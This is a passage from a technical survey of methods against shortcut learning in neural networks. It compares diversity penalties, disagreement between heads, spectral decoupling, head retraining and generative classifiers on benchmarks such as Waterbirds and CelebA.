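Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extended the idea from the input to every layer of a network. After training a network, Yunis finds the three input directions with the largest singular values in each weight matrix. The next network starts from new random weights, and after each training step the method removes those directions from its weight matrices. If the columns of $V$ are the directions collected so far, each gradient $G$ becomes

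$$G\,(I - VV^\top).$$

Each round adds three more directions per layer to the list.

Yunis tested this on the same kind of collage with a four-layer network. In the first round, replacing the digit with one from the other class reversed nearly every answer, and replacing the photograph changed almost none. In later rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors in at least 60% of cases. The networks had learned to use the vehicles in the photographs, without any information about which part of the image to use. Treating each weight matrix as one long list of numbers did not achieve this, and neither did Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to a matrix's minor directions.

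However, removing more and more directions eventually destroyed the information about the digit. As a result, the later networks switched to the photograph instead of using both halves of the collage, and they became less accurate on ordinary collages. The improvement inside the networks was also uncertain. Probes of the middle layers of five early networks told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for five late ones, but the late figure had a margin of error of 3.9 points.

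The method didn't clearly help larger networks. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures, combined their representations, and trained a linear classifier on them for CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs with 100 classes:

| Source of the representation | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| one network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| ten networks from random starting points | 29.8% |
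| ten networks, each avoiding earlier directions | 30.4% |
| ten networks, with a penalty for similar representations | 35.7% |

Yunis suspects that the networks still represented the old features, only along new directions. The last row shows the result of a penalty that compares how similar each pair of images is in one network's representation with how similar it is in the other's. Rearranging the same features doesn't change these similarities, so it can't lower the penalty. This penalty improved accuracy by six points over an ordinary ensemble, so training for diversity can help even when nobody specifies the features.

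The same penalty didn't help language models. Yunis trained them on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, where no version of the penalty did better than an ordinary ensemble. The models had learned representations that looked different but led to nearly the same predictions. Methods that compared the predictions themselves, or gave extra weight to words that earlier models predicted poorly, made no clear difference either.

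### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to train several classifiers together and penalise them for being similar. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained sets of 32 small classifiers and penalised each pair by the dot product of their gradients at each training example. In the swan example, a classifier that uses the colour score $c$ has the gradient $(1, 0, 0)$, and one that uses the outline score $h$ has $(0, 0, 1)$, so their penalty is 0. Two copies of the colour classifier would have a penalty of 1.

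The classifiers must all fit the training labels, so they agree on the training images. Their different gradients make their predictions diverge as an input moves away from those images. But the penalty can miss a shared feature whose effect has levelled off, as colour's did in the earlier example with the score $\tanh(10c) + 0.1g$.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages with four parts, each of which predicted the label: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit, even with several popular forms of regularisation, and performed at chance when only one of the other parts was informative. The penalty produced classifiers that used patterns the ordinary networks had ignored. Choosing one of the 32 classifiers remains a problem, because they all fit the training data.

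Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make the choice with a few labels from the new setting. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the new ones also include cows on sand. Their method is as follows:

1. Train two heads on a shared encoder. Both must label the training photographs correctly, but their answers on the new, unlabelled photographs should be statistically independent.
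2. Find the new photographs on which the heads disagree most, and have a person label a few.
3. Keep the head that labels more of these correctly.

The heads' answers should be independent rather than opposite, because a head that always gives the opposite answer is using the same feature. Another term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

In tasks where a shortcut predicted every training label, this method did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 15% when the researchers tuned the methods without information about the backgrounds.

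If every cow in the new photographs were also on grass, the cow head and the grass head would agree on all of them, and the method couldn't separate the two. Because the method keeps only one head, the final classifier may also use no more features than an ordinary one, such as only the animal instead of only the background.

### Penalising large scores

In gradient starvation, a strong feature makes the loss small before the network has learned the others. *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the scores. For two classes, the loss on each example becomes

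$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}s^2,$$

where $s$ is the score and $m = ys$, as before. In the simplified theory of *Gradient Starvation*, features then no longer slow one another's learning.

A linear classifier shows how this works. Its weights now change at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \big(g(m) - \lambda m\big)\,yx, \qquad g(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^m}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor in brackets is zero when $m \approx 3.4$. Training pushes lower scores up and higher scores down, toward this same value for every example.

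Suppose the background is a feature of size 3 and the bird a feature of size 1. In 95% of the training images both point to the correct class, and in the other 5% the background points to the wrong one. With ordinary training, the size of the background's contribution to the score settles at about 1.5. The bird's contribution keeps growing, but increasingly slowly, and the classifier gets the mismatched images wrong until that contribution exceeds 1.5. With the penalty, the scores can all reach 3.4 only if the background has no weight, so the classifier learns to use the bird alone.

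The penalty makes no such difference if the background always matches the bird. The factor in brackets then applies equally to both weights, which stay in the ratio 3:1. Yunis similarly objects that spectral decoupling needs data in which the simple feature isn't a perfect predictor. More precisely, the penalty pushes a network towards using another feature when the first one can't easily give every example the same score.

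*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) describes a second version, which pulls the scores toward a chosen value instead of zero. With two classes, this requires tuning four settings instead of one.

### Retraining the head

Deep feature reweighting, described earlier as a way to diagnose failures under distribution shift, is also one of the fixes that take the least computation. Kirichenko and colleagues needed only a small set of images, but each image needed a group label so that they could balance the groups. For CelebA, this means labelling the person's gender as well as the hair colour.

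In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) balanced only the classes, without using group labels. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 68.9%, but not on Waterbirds, where it went from 32.2% to 31.6%. With group labels, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 85.0% on CelebA and 53.9% on Waterbirds, also without pretraining. The two studies trained their networks differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels. Balancing the classes can help only when it also makes the misleading feature less predictive.

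### Modelling the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, and can stop learning once a few features predict the class. A *generative classifier* learns how likely the input is given each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and uses Bayes' theorem to choose the class with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. To model pictures of waterbirds well, a generative classifier has to learn what both the birds and the backgrounds look like.

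For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used the network to predict that noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error. For text, they put a class marker at the start and chose the class whose marker made the rest of the text most probable.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and on two datasets in which the source of the images changes between training and testing. Camelyon contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, with test images taken at a different time from the training images. The table gives accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy under the shift for the other datasets. "Train twice" trains a second network with extra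 weight on the examples that were difficult for the first.

| Dataset | Ordinary, under shift | Train twice, under shift | Generative, under shift | Ordinary, no shift | Generative, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
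| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

These are large gains for a method that uses no information about the shift, even to choose its settings. On CivilComments, however, the generative classifier gained eight points of accuracy in the worst group but lost eleven overall. Retraining the head with balanced classes reached 58.1% in the worst group and kept overall accuracy at 90.1%. On CelebA, retraining the head this way was within half a point of the generative classifier in the worst group and more accurate overall.

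Several controls support the explanation that generative classifiers do better because they model the whole input. Gradients from typical examples soon almost vanished in the ordinary text classifier, but not in the generative one. Using larger ordinary networks didn't help with the images. The most direct test used the same text model for both objectives. Training it to predict the text as well as the class, but without giving it the class first, left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

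In the Waterbirds comparison, the diffusion model used images compressed by a network that had already been trained on other pictures, so it did not learn entirely from scratch. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted only to the training images, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the ordinary network's. On Camelyon, the simpler compression raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

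A generative classifier has to learn all the features, but it doesn't have to rely on them equally. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud. If the features are independent within each class, the weight on a feature is proportional to its average in the positive class divided by its variance within the class. Suppose the core feature averages $\pm 1$ with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature is $\pm 1$ and right 90% of the time. With plenty of data, the weights are proportional to

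$$\frac{1}{0.15^2} \approx 44 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8}{0.36} \approx 2.2.$$

The classifier nearly ignores the spurious feature. In the experiments, this took as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands.

If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight falls to 2.8, only slightly more than the spurious feature's. The classifier is then right only 63% of the time when the spurious feature is wrong. Li and colleagues found that the generative method did worse than logistic regression in this case, with or without the shift. So generative classifiers give more weight to features that are consistent within each class, which helps when those features are also the stable ones.

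The main practical problem is that the image models need a lot of computation to classify an image. Training one takes about three days on a single graphics processor, but classifying one image with two possible classes takes 200 runs of a network about 15 times the size of a ResNet-50. With FMoW's 62 classes, it takes about 8,200 runs per image. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractically large. The text version needs only one run per class.

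### Choosing which features to trust

Using more features also means that more of them can mislead the classifier. Suppose some of the nine weak features in the ten-feature example reverse. The table gives the error rates of a classifier that uses one feature chosen at random, one that adds up all nine, and one that adds up only those that didn't reverse.

| Features that reverse | One at random | All nine | Only the stable ones |
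|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| two | 31% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| five | 54% | 63% | 2.3% |

If we don't know which features will fail, adding them all up will probably work well when most of them stay predictive, but badly when most of their correlations with the label reverse together. In both cases, it is better to know which features to leave out.

Ordinary training data can't supply that knowledge. As Teney and colleagues point out, if bird shapes and blue skies predict the label equally well, the same images could belong to a task in which the label really does refer to the sky. The information has to come from somewhere else, and the methods differ in where they get it:

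| Method | Extra information | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the head | group labels for a small set | a gain on CelebA from balancing classes, but none on Waterbirds |
| Two heads that disagree | unlabelled examples from the new setting and a few labels | no way to find or choose the heads |
| Penalty on similar gradients | any evidence for choosing a classifier | a varied set of classifiers, some of which use the shortcut |
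| OrthoP | none | more robustness to noise in the representation |
| Avoiding earlier directions | none | new features on collages, but no clear gain in larger networks |
| Spectral decoupling | none | an effect that depends on how evenly the dominant feature scores the examples |
| Generative classifiers | none | gains under all five shifts, with lower ordinary accuracy on two datasets |

A person can sometimes choose between heads without any labels from the new setting. Lee and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom already have a chest drain. A classifier may learn to detect the drain and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Standard tools can highlight the part of the image that each head uses, so a doctor could reject the head that relies on the drain. This works when the features are in different places and the doctor knows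 which one matters. It would be much harder to choose between two faint textures in the same tissue.

Training on data from several environments can also help. If a scanner artefact predicts cancer at one hospital but not at another, a training method can discourage the classifier from using features whose relation to the label varies between hospitals. But if the artefact predicts cancer at all the training hospitals, the method won't discourage its use, and the classifier could still fail at a new hospital where the artefact doesn't predict cancer.

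Researchers can also use information about the shift when they choose a method's settings. The "train twice" method doesn't explicitly need group labels, but researchers have often tuned it on labelled data from the shifted setting. When Li and colleagues tuned it on ordinary data instead, it did worse than ordinary training on two of the five datasets and gained less than one point on Waterbirds. In one experiment, *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* tuned the four settings of the second penalty directly on the test images. A hospital using the method would have to choose those settings before seeing the images on which it might fail.
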